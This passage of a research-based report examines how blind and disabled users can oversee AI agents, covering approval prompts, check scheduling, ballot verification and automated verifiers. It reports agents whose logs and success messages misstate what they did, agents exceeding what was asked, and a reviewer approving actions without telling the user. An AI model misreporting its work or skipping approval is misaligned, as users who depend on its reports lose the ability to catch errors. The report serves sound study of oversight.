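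If the agent can take a screenshot, it should look at the chart before reporting. It should also present the details in a form the user can explore. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work on ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore an image by touch in several layers. They became more sceptical of the AI's errors than when they read captions, perhaps because exploring the parts gave them more chances to notice that something didn't fit. A list of a chart's bars, labels and legend entries might have a similar effect.

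### Medicine labels and tax forms

Outside spreadsheets, a missed error can do more damage. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI, 1,070 of them disabled, between July and October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) includes two accounts of errors by AI tools that read printed text. One person photographed a tube of skin medication, asked for the directions and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI gave information that would have led to serious filing mistakes if the person hadn't checked with a human.

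The second error is probably more dangerous than the first, though less alarming. The user caught the first without help because people don't chew ointments. A wrong figure on a tax form sounds like any other figure, and this user found it only because someone else read the form. For medicines, a radio tag on the package is sometimes a better source than a camera or a helper. Some respondents in *It's trained by non-disabled people* used ScripTalk, which reads medication details from such a tag.

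In a follow-up to the same survey, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 622 people who used AI for visual descriptions, a category that includes reading text aloud. The table combines their figures with Silverman and colleagues' figures on privacy.

| | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI descriptions at least once a day | 51% | 9% |
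| Used them to read text | 93% | 60% |
| Reported a mistake that had hurt them | 21% | 9% |
| Would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive papers if the tool neither saved nor shared the images | 60% | 55% |
| Would choose AI if it shared the images with a tech company | 16% | 21% |

Blind and low-vision users were more than twice as likely to report harm. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this may be because these users couldn't confirm what was in the image, but also note that some relied on AI for financial and medical papers. Blind and low-vision users also used AI far more often, so they had more chances to encounter an error. But people can report only the mistakes they discover, so the true figure may be higher.

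Disabled people also rated AI descriptions as somewhat more accurate than nondisabled people did, but they rated AI captions of speech as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues conclude that disabled people notice caption errors more easily than description errors. It is plausible that they missed description errors, since 290 of the 458 disabled description users were blind or had low vision. The caption figures support the conclusion only weakly, because 473 of the 527 disabled caption users had no hearing loss.

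### Sighted help as the last resort

All but one of the spreadsheet users told Perera and colleagues that they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. A sighted helper can spot a duplicated legend in a second or two but is less reliable for errors that look normal. Someone who doesn't know the correct value may approve a neat chart with a wrong data point, so the user still has to check the numbers.

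The timing of human help also matters. Earlier research cited in *AI and Accessibility* found that a wrong description from a computer-vision system could mislead blind people so badly that even human help didn't fully correct their understanding. A helper who comes in at the end may first have to persuade the user that the AI was wrong.

Blind users lose the most privacy when they get help with the documents that most need checking. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls a human volunteer when the AI is unreliable about "a document or money", which may mean showing a stranger a bank letter. The survey suggests that many blind people would rather avoid this, as 60% would choose AI over a human reader if the images stayed private. But only 16% would choose the AI if it sent their data to a company's servers, as most agents do. For many people, then, sharing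 papers with an AI company is a greater intrusion than showing them to a human reader, and a tool that runs entirely on their own device would be better than either. Such a tool still can't replace the human helper if it makes mistakes that its user doesn't notice.

Depending on others also takes time and sometimes money. One blind survey respondent had to take an online language test that forbade other open programs, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Someone who needs a colleague to approve every chart can't finish a report when no colleague is available, and may worry about seeming less competent than their teammates.

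Sighted help is still worth getting when a mistake would be serious and could only be detected by sight, but people can use it sparingly. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* checked some results with a sighted partner to learn the AI's limits and when to feel confident in it. In an hour of such checks, the teacher could learn that her agent gets formulas right but often crowds its charts. She could then ask for sighted help only with the charts.

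The teacher can also limit what her helper sees. A colleague checking whether a chart's legend is cut off doesn't need the students' names, so the agent could make a copy of the workbook with numbers in their place. Before sending the copy, the teacher could search it for a few of the names to make sure they are gone.

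## What sighted overseers miss, and when an agent should ask

A sighted helper can spot a cut-off legend because she is checking one finished chart for one fault. Overseeing an agent through a whole task is much harder, and people who can see everything it does still miss many of its mistakes. Microsoft researchers studied this with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent designed to keep its user involved. The user can edit the agent's plan, watch its browser, take over the mouse and read an action trace with screenshots. The agent also asks for approval before an action it can't undo.

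### Three studies of Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: putting a pizza in a cart, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

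The aquarium job went worst, with wrong answers in ten of twelve completed attempts. In six of them the agent estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The specification took the longest to review, nearly nine minutes per task on average.

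People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and selecting one showed the relevant part of the trace and the screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the original one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

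| | Original display | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The last column gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their judgments were only slightly better overall, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

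Accuracy improved by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display led them to reject fewer correct answers but didn't help them catch more mistakes.

These numbers are small. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so it is consistent with a real benefit or some harm, and the interval for misplaced confidence starts at 0.01, just above zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks made people overconfident. They placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

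The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily notice more of the ones that remain, and may well look less carefully as mistakes become rare.

### What follows for a spoken trace

None of the three studies tested speech, so we can only infer what their findings mean for blind users. Sighted participants found the trace long and repetitive even though they could skim it. A trace of 60 entries with 15 words each takes five minutes to hear at 180 words a minute. Many screen-reader users listen faster than that, but they still can't glance down the list for an entry that looks odd. If people who can skim the full trace miss errors in it, blind users are unlikely to catch them by hearing it read aloud.

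A spoken trace would also repeat the false entry about the cart. The participant with the fries could have checked the actual cart in the next panel, but a blind user who hears "three items added" has to go to the shop's page and find the cart to discover the error.

The list of assumptions is probably the part most worth speaking. It is short, and it contains what the user couldn't have known to ask about. For the aquarium passes, the agent could report:

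> Annual passes would save you about $120, but I'm not sure of this. I couldn't find the price for a five-year-old, so I estimated it. I also assumed you don't live in Washington State, whose residents pay less.

The $120 figure is invented, but the agent did make both assumptions. Only two participants noticed the one about residence, one because they were watching at the right moment and the other because the agent had prompted them.

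The result about confidence suggests that agents should be careful how they report requirements. Hearing "met" after each of six requirements could have the same effect as seeing six green ticks. It seems better for the agent to begin with whatever it couldn't establish, as in the example, and let the user ask for the rest. A study would have to measure whether this makes blind users less confident in wrong answers, since the sighted participants liked the display that misled them.

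Sighted testers may also lead developers away from what blind users need. Most participants who expressed a preference wanted more visual help, such as highlighted screenshots or a note beside the cursor. Only one mentioned that text explanations could be useful for screen readers.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

People in the Magentic-UI studies judged tasks that were already finished. An agent can also stop partway and ask whether everything is right so far. This check is meant to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, whereas Morae pauses to let the user choose between options. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often these checks are worth making.

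They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents from 2025. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one hotel search, the activity list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July. When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages:

1. Confirm: they compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
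3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Checking more often means more confirming but less diagnosing and redoing. To find the best balance, Zhou and colleagues suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and that the agent will next ask after step j. In slightly shortened notation, the expected time from then on is:

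T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + f(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(i, j) | Expected time still needed to finish the task correctly, if the next check comes after step j |
| c(j) | Time the user needs to confirm the state after step j |
| P(i, j) | Probability that every step after i, up to and including j, is right |
| V(j) | Expected time still needed from step j on, if the agent places all later checks as well as possible. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step |
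| Σ | The sum over every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be |
| F(i, m) | Probability that the first error is at step m, so that the steps between i and m are right and m is wrong |
| D(i, m) | Time the user needs to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m one by one |
| f(m) | Time the user needs to explain the correction |
| R(m, j) | Time the agent needs to redo the steps from m to j |
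| V(m − 1) | Expected time still needed from the last correct step, once the user has found the error |

The first term is the time the user always spends on the check. The second covers the case where nothing is wrong and the agent continues. The third covers the cases where something is wrong, each weighted by its probability. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps because that takes the same time under any schedule. A program calculates the values backwards from the last step and picks the schedule with the lowest total.

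The calculation assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils the steps after it, and that the user doesn't know the task well, so she inspects the steps in order. It also assumes that she never overlooks an error at a check, because once she approves a state, the program treats everything before it as correct. That wasn't true even of the eight people in the first study, who failed to identify an existing error in 5 of their 40 trials.

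### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent that shopped for a list of items, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with extra checks at the times the formula gave. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the extra checks (229 seconds on average instead of 265). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the extra checks, and 7 preferred to check only at the end.

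The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had only the latest steps to consider.

However, every one of these paired tasks contained an error. When the agent makes no mistake, extra checks can only add time, so the average time saved in ordinary use would be smaller. The researchers set the simulated agent's success rate at between 87.5% and 93% per step, so it would complete about a third of tasks without an error. Current agents do much better on short tasks. The researchers calculated that the best schedule for a 16-step task has a check after nearly every step when at most 70% of steps succeed, and a single check at the end when 99% do.

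Participants didn't always want more checks on tasks where the agent was less reliable. Many considered shopping trivial and wanted few checks there, although the real agents had often failed at it.

### A twelve-step grocery order

Suppose a grocery order takes twelve steps before payment and the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.95^12, or 54%. If the agent stops after every four steps, each block of four has an 81% chance of being right. If a block contains an error, the user has at most four steps to search and the agent has at most four to redo.

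The formula shows whether the extra stops save time overall. In one of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing a step 10 seconds. With a single check at the end, the total time averages 68 seconds, including 41 seconds spent redoing steps. With three checks, it averages 57 seconds, including 36 spent on confirming. With two checks, after steps 6 and 12, it averages 55 seconds. These totals leave out the time for explaining corrections, which on average is the same for every schedule.

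The illustration below extends this example to a user who checks by ear. The new numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Each check now takes her 30 seconds, about the time needed to hear 90 words at an ordinary speaking pace. In the last column, half of the agent's errors are also ones she can't perceive however often she checks, such as a detail that appears only in a product photograph.

| When the agent stops for a check | 10 seconds per check, all errors caught | 30 seconds per check, all errors caught | 30 seconds per check, half the errors imperceptible |
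|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 135 seconds | 387 seconds | 373 seconds |
| Every 2 steps | 79 seconds | 211 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Every 3 steps | 63 seconds | 155 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Every 4 steps | 57 seconds | 129 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Every 6 steps | **55 seconds** | 107 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Only at the end | 68 seconds | **100 seconds** | **65 seconds** |
| Orders that end up free of errors | 100% | 100% | 73% |

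The best schedule drops from two checks to one when a check takes more than about 23 seconds, because the midway check then takes more time than it saves. But a user who checks slowly probably diagnoses slowly too, which favors keeping the midway check. If inspecting a step also takes three times as long, the two schedules in the second column are nearly equal, at 119 seconds with two checks and 121 with one.

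The last column shows why time shouldn't be the only measure. The more errors she can't perceive, the less time she spends on fixes, so the formula gives a schedule with fewer checks and a lower total time. Yet 27% of her orders arrive with a mistake under every schedule in the table. Adding a penalty for each unnoticed mistake wouldn't change which schedule is best, because it would add the same amount to every row.

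The result would be different if she missed errors through inattention. Suppose each check gives her an independent 50% chance of noticing an error. If the agent stops every four steps, she misses an error in the first four steps at all three checks only one time in eight. With a single check at the end, she misses it half the time. Extra checks help this user, especially when mistakes are serious.

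A designer therefore needs to know why a user misses errors before deciding how often the agent should ask. If the information never reaches the user, asking again achieves nothing, so the agent should put it into words or find another way to verify the step. If the information reaches the user but checking it is slow, the agent can shorten the check. "The basket has eight items, all the brands you named" takes about five seconds, which is short enough to make a midway check worthwhile again, provided the agent has read the basket and isn't repeating what it planned to buy.

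### What commercial agents ask before they act

The timing model assumes the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, which isn't true of a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later work study mandatory checks for such high-stakes actions, and commercial agents already have some. OpenAI's date back to Operator, its agent from early 2025. The *Operator System Card* says the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed, then required confirmation for actions such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. The web accessibility guidelines require safeguards for a similar set of actions, but not for most messages.

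The table compares the rules of four products as of late 2026. The first row is based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the company's browser extension for Claude. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers an agent that works in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers one that works in a browser on the user's own computer. The last row is based on Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, which covers the company's Work agent.

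| Agent | Purchases | Messages | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Forbidden in every mode | Asks in manual mode, may go ahead in automatic mode | Asks before permanent deletions |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks in the chat | Asks if the action is hard to reverse or makes a commitment | Asks if the action is hard to reverse |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Asks | Asks before sharing personal information | Asks |
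| Mistral's Work | Asks before it creates or changes anything in a connected tool | Asks | Asks |

OpenAI goes further for purchases by its dots. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes this as one check per purchase. The check protects well against payments the user knows nothing about, but a face scan shows only that the right person is there, not that the blind shopper has heard which milk is in the basket or that the woman with dementia remembers asking for it. Someone who can't move his arms would also find it hard to give a fingerprint. Steele adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the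 purchase over time. This approval step may therefore not be permanent.

Messages have the weakest protection in the table. Claude in Chrome asks before each action in manual mode, uses an automated review to decide which actions need the user's approval in automatic mode, and skips approvals in a third mode. Automatic mode is the default in the extension's newer side panel, and sending a message isn't on the list of actions that always need permission. A wrong message can do as much harm as a wrong purchase. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a September 2026 news report that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

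Some of these rules depend on the user watching. OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, had a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* reported in 2025 that sending emails also required active supervision. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for its browser, describes a pause on banking sites "to ensure you're watching".

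Such a condition uses a person's presence as evidence of oversight, but a blind person's presence is very little evidence of it. She could keep the window in front and press a key whenever the agent asks whether she is there, and still not know what it was doing in her bank account.

The cloud browser works on the opposite assumption. It keeps working after the user closes her computer and stops when it needs an answer. This suits someone who can't watch, as long as the request reaches her and gives her enough information to decide. Claude's automatic mode falls in between. It doesn't require anyone to watch, but for money, messages and important files, Anthropic advises users to "stay close and review what Claude does". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that the user remains responsible for whatever the agent does in the browser. A blind user therefore has the same responsibility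 as a sighted one, but fewer ways to exercise it. Manual mode is the safer setting for her messages, though she may have to answer a great many questions.

Written rules don't guarantee that an agent will ask. Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. With the setting "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes let an automated reviewer approve an action without telling the user, for example when creating an email draft. The researchers found this in the browser's technical log. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't switch the reviewer off. Someone who relies on the setting will assume that nothing has happened until the agent asks, though a sighted user might see the draft appear.

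### Approving by habit

An agent that asks about everything causes the opposite problem, the confirmation fatigue that the W3C paper warns of. People were approving things by habit well before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research in which few people paid attention to the permissions a phone app requested, and many accepted consent dialogs because the dialogs looked like others they had seen.

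Programmers, who have used agents the longest, report the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. The paper warns developers against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect only fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what would happen, for example because it showed a command but not the files the command would affect. Because the paper covers only reported incidents, it can't show how often people approve something harmful.

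The second problem is easier to fix than the first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on one line, and that some ask only "Allow this action?". A sighted user can work out what "this action" is by looking at the page behind the prompt. A screen-reader user whose focus has moved to the dialog hears the question and two buttons. After the tenth such question she will know which key means "Allow" and may press it before the speech has finished. No study has measured this, but the evidence from sighted users gives no reason to expect blind users to avoid the habit.

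Agents also have to show fewer prompts, because better wording won't fix prompts that appear too often. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants liked it when the agent asked for missing details, and two wanted it to collect its questions into one interruption. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or refusing. For the grocery order, this would mean the agent stops once during the shopping to ask about any open choices and once before payment, and the user can change the order at each stop.

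Users can also approve a boundary once instead of approving each action. Anthropic reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, shows 84% fewer approval prompts when it can act freely inside a sealed-off part of the computer, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A shopper could similarly let the agent fill a basket at one shop, up to £40, and do nothing else, which would limit what a mistake could cost her.

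An agent can still make mistakes within its limits. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had agents that did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions. An agent with a £40 limit can buy a carton of cow's milk without exceeding it, and the shopper will learn of the mistake only if something other than her approval reveals it.

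## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own report

Blind voters in the United States already have to check a computer's work. Many use a ballot-marking machine, which reads the contests aloud through headphones, takes the voter's choices and prints a paper ballot for a separate scanner to count. The machine lets them vote without telling a helper whom they chose. But if a fault or an attacker makes it print a different name, a voter who can't see the paper needs another way to find out.

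### Who reads the ballot back

If a voting machine reads a voter's choices aloud from memory, she hears the names she picked whatever is on the paper, so the audio is little evidence that the paper is right. Under an earlier draft of the federal voting-system guidelines, according to Baquis of the US Access Board, accessible machines that print a record for voters to verify had to include a mechanism that reads that record and turns it into audio. This would catch a printing fault but is weaker against an attacker. If the same software controls the printer and the voice, someone who alters the printed name can also make the voice repeat the name the voter chose.

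The voter gets better evidence from a device that the machine's software doesn't control, such as her own phone. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot marking devices make voting universal* recommends designing paper ballots so that voters' own text-recognition tools can read them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied how well common phone apps do this. A phone may misread a word, but it reads only what is printed on the paper, so the voter will normally hear if the ballot has the wrong name.

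A read-back presents the actual result, taken from where it is stored, in a form the person can perceive. An agent's report has the same weakness as the voting machine's voice, but a shopper can read the shop's own order page with her screen reader, without going through the agent.

Election specialists call the underlying principle software independence. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. The software may still fail, but people must be able to detect a wrong outcome. Version 2.0 of the federal guidelines requires this property, and manufacturers usually meet the requirement with paper records that officials can audit (US Election Assistance Commission, 2025).

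An audit of paper ballots can expose a scanner that miscounts, but not a ballot-marking machine that prints the wrong name, because only the voter knows whom she chose. Verified Voting, which campaigns for secure elections, therefore wants the guidelines to require machines to prompt voters to check their printed ballots.

Blind voters are entitled to make that check too. NIST noted in a paper on combining accessibility with software independence that US law requires accessible voting systems to give them the same opportunity to take part as other voters, with the same privacy and independence. Under version 2.0, people who vote by audio or can't use a touch screen must have the same functions as everyone else, including verification. The goal, according to NIST's guide to the requirements, is for every voter to be able to mark, review, cast and verify a ballot "independently and privately".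 But NIST (2023) reported that the machines' instructions did not encourage voters to verify their ballots, and recorded the complaint that "Paper just isn't accessible".

### How often voters notice an altered ballot

Even people who can read a printed record often don't check it. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries in 2019. They recruited 241 people to vote on real voting machines that they had modified to change one contest on every printed ballot. Of the 91 who received no reminder or other help, 40% looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

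Neither a sign asking voters to check their printed ballots nor a reminder before they started voting made a measurable difference. Reminders after the ballot was printed worked somewhat better. When a poll worker at the scanner asked voters whether they had carefully reviewed each selection, 4 of 31 reported the change to their ballot. When voters also carried a written list of candidates to vote for, 18 of 21 reported it. These groups are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Some people who noticed a change doubted themselves, and five thought they might have made the mistake.

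Kortum and colleagues (2022) reported a more optimistic result in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* Participants were required to compare the printed ballot with the list they had used to vote, and they made only 4 errors across 1,440 contests. Ordinary elections don't require this comparison. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes observations at a real polling place where half the voters didn't inspect their ballots and the rest looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, although each ballot had 18 contests.

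The studies suggest that people check well when someone asks them to at the right moment and they have a list to compare against. The principal's request is already such a list, so the agent should keep it in the principal's own words and present it just before the read-back. The woman with dementia needs this most, but the voting studies suggest that it would help the other two shoppers too.

An election can also tolerate some voters not checking their ballots, because others may notice the fault. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that in a contest with a 1% margin, an attacker who altered just enough ballots to change the result would cause about 20 complaints per 1,000 voters if voters corrected 80% of the altered ballots. If they corrected 20%, there would be 1.25 complaints per 1,000, probably too few to raise an alarm. Only one person can complain about a grocery order, so she needs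 help checking it.

### How a verifier judges an agent's work

A verifier is a person, program or model, other than the acting agent, that judges whether the task was done. Developers build automated verifiers mainly to train and test agents, but the same programs could check an order for someone who can't inspect it. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed at Microsoft, works from the request, the action trace, the agent's final answer and all the screenshots. For a grocery order, it would proceed roughly like this:

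1. A model turns the request into separate criteria, such as "one litre of oat milk" and "delivery by Thursday evening". It doesn't see the agent's work at this stage, because it might otherwise tailor the criteria to what the agent did.
2. The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. This way it can find a delivery slot that appeared only briefly, 30 screenshots before the end.
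3. It scores the criteria from the action trace alone, then again with the screenshots. If the trace records oat milk and the screenshot shows cow's milk, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
5. It gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that did everything right until the shop demanded a password it didn't have can get full marks for its work and still fail the task.

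A screenshot may show a finished document that the agent never saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can also open the files, databases and settings the agent left behind. It distinguishes attested evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's message that it saved the file. The agent's message can help the verifier decide where to look, but it can't by itself establish that a requirement is met.

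When VeriCUA has direct access to the device, it needs only one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, but two separate pieces of contrary evidence to give a verdict of failure. If it has too little evidence for either verdict, it abstains. In one test, an agent was supposed to record a single video on a phone and reported success. The phone's media store contained three clips, so VeriCUA rejected the report, but two other verifiers accepted it.

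On the Android phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of the agent's attempts when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also inspect files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed attempts in both cases.

### False acceptances

For a user who can't check the result, the most important figure is how often a verifier accepts failed work. The first three rows of the table come from Rosset and colleagues, who compared verifiers with human judgements on two sets of web tasks, with 140 and 106 attempts. WebVoyager and WebJudge are older verifiers, shown with their original models. The last two rows come from Sun and colleagues, who used each benchmark's own scoring program as the standard. In VeriCUA's row, abstentions count as rejections.

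| Verifier | Tasks | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Web, two sets | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge | Web, two sets | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier | Web, two sets | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| Model that sees only the last screenshot | Phone, desktop, scientific software | 15%, 28% and 25% | 30%, 25% and 40% |
| VeriCUA | Phone, desktop, scientific software | 8%, 14% and 5% | 12%, 29% and 40% |

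The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failure in the first set, but it rejected about a third of the successes in both sets. A user would have to investigate many orders that had nothing wrong with them. Similarly, giving WebVoyager a newer model, GPT-5.2, cut false acceptances in the first set from 45% to 10% but raised false rejections from 24% to 44%.

Verifiers have improved quickly. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automated judges with the verdicts of six experts on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Every judge was wrong in at least 30% of the cases it accepted.

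Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. In *AgentRewardBench*, the experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers 931 attempts at phone tasks, reports 88.4% agreement between annotators. Rosset and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the second set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier scored 0.58 against the human verdict, and pairs of humans scored between 0.53 and 0.57 against each other.

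The verifier also detected problems that people had missed. After reading its reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the result fits the Magentic-UI studies, in which sighted people accepted many wrong answers.

False acceptances are more common when the agent has reported success. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA accepted about 20% of false completion reports, well above the rates in the table. The table's rates are probably lower because many failed attempts end with the agent giving up, and those are easy to reject. The 20% figure is more relevant to a user who has been told "Your order is complete."

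VeriCUA takes about 100 seconds per check on a phone task, and Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to preparing training data than to live use. But a blind shopper might wait that long for a check that a sighted shopper could make at a glance, especially if the verifier runs after she places the order, while she can still cancel for free.

### What a second verifier adds

How much a verifier helps depends on how many of the agent's reports are true. Suppose 39% of completion reports are true, as in the 2025 field study that led to Morae, and each verifier accepts 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports when the user relies only on reports that every verifier has accepted.

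| Reports the user relies on | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's reports | 390 | 610 | 39% |
| Accepted by one verifier | 351 | 122 | 74% |
| Accepted by two verifiers with independent errors | 316 | 24 | 93% |
| Accepted by two verifiers with partly shared errors | 336 | 79 | 81% |
| Accepted by two verifiers with identical errors | 351 | 122 | 74% |

An independent second verifier accepts 20% of the 122 remaining false reports, which leaves 24. It also rejects 10% of the true ones. A second verifier that repeats the first one's mistakes changes nothing, although the user now hears that two programs have approved her order.

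Real verifiers fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

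n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

The row for partly shared errors uses the same correlation. Two such verifiers both accept a false report 13% of the time (0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking an agent's work, so the 81% only illustrates how much of the second verifier's benefit can disappear.

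Other research found that adding judges brings little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of models did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a different company's model made little difference among the newest models in Hossain and colleagues' test, where errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Errors of frontier models and of smaller, freely available ones were nearly unrelated (0.07), but the smaller models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel did slightly worse than the three frontier models from different companies.

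Giving the second verifier different evidence may help more. On phone tasks, Sun and colleagues had several runs of VeriCUA read stored data, then added a check of screenshots and images. This improved the verdicts more than adding runs of the same kind. For the grocery order, one verifier could read the checkout page and another the shop's email, so that a misleading page wouldn't affect both verdicts.

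As agents improve, a larger share of the verifier's warnings are false alarms. If 90% of reports are true, the same verifier raises that to 98%, but it rejects 90 true reports and 80 false ones, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms. A principal who can't easily investigate these warnings may start to ignore them. A useful warning would include what the verifier couldn't establish and where she can check it, for example "I couldn't find the delivery date in the shop's email."

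### Emails, bank records and saved files

A verifier that can read files and databases is of limited use for checking an online order, because the shop won't let it search the shop's database. The user has to rely on what the shop and her bank send her. These records are stronger evidence than the agent's message because the agent didn't write them, but each one proves only something fairly narrow.

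| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's confirmation email | The shop accepted an order with these items, price and address | Whether the right items arrive, and any details the email omits |
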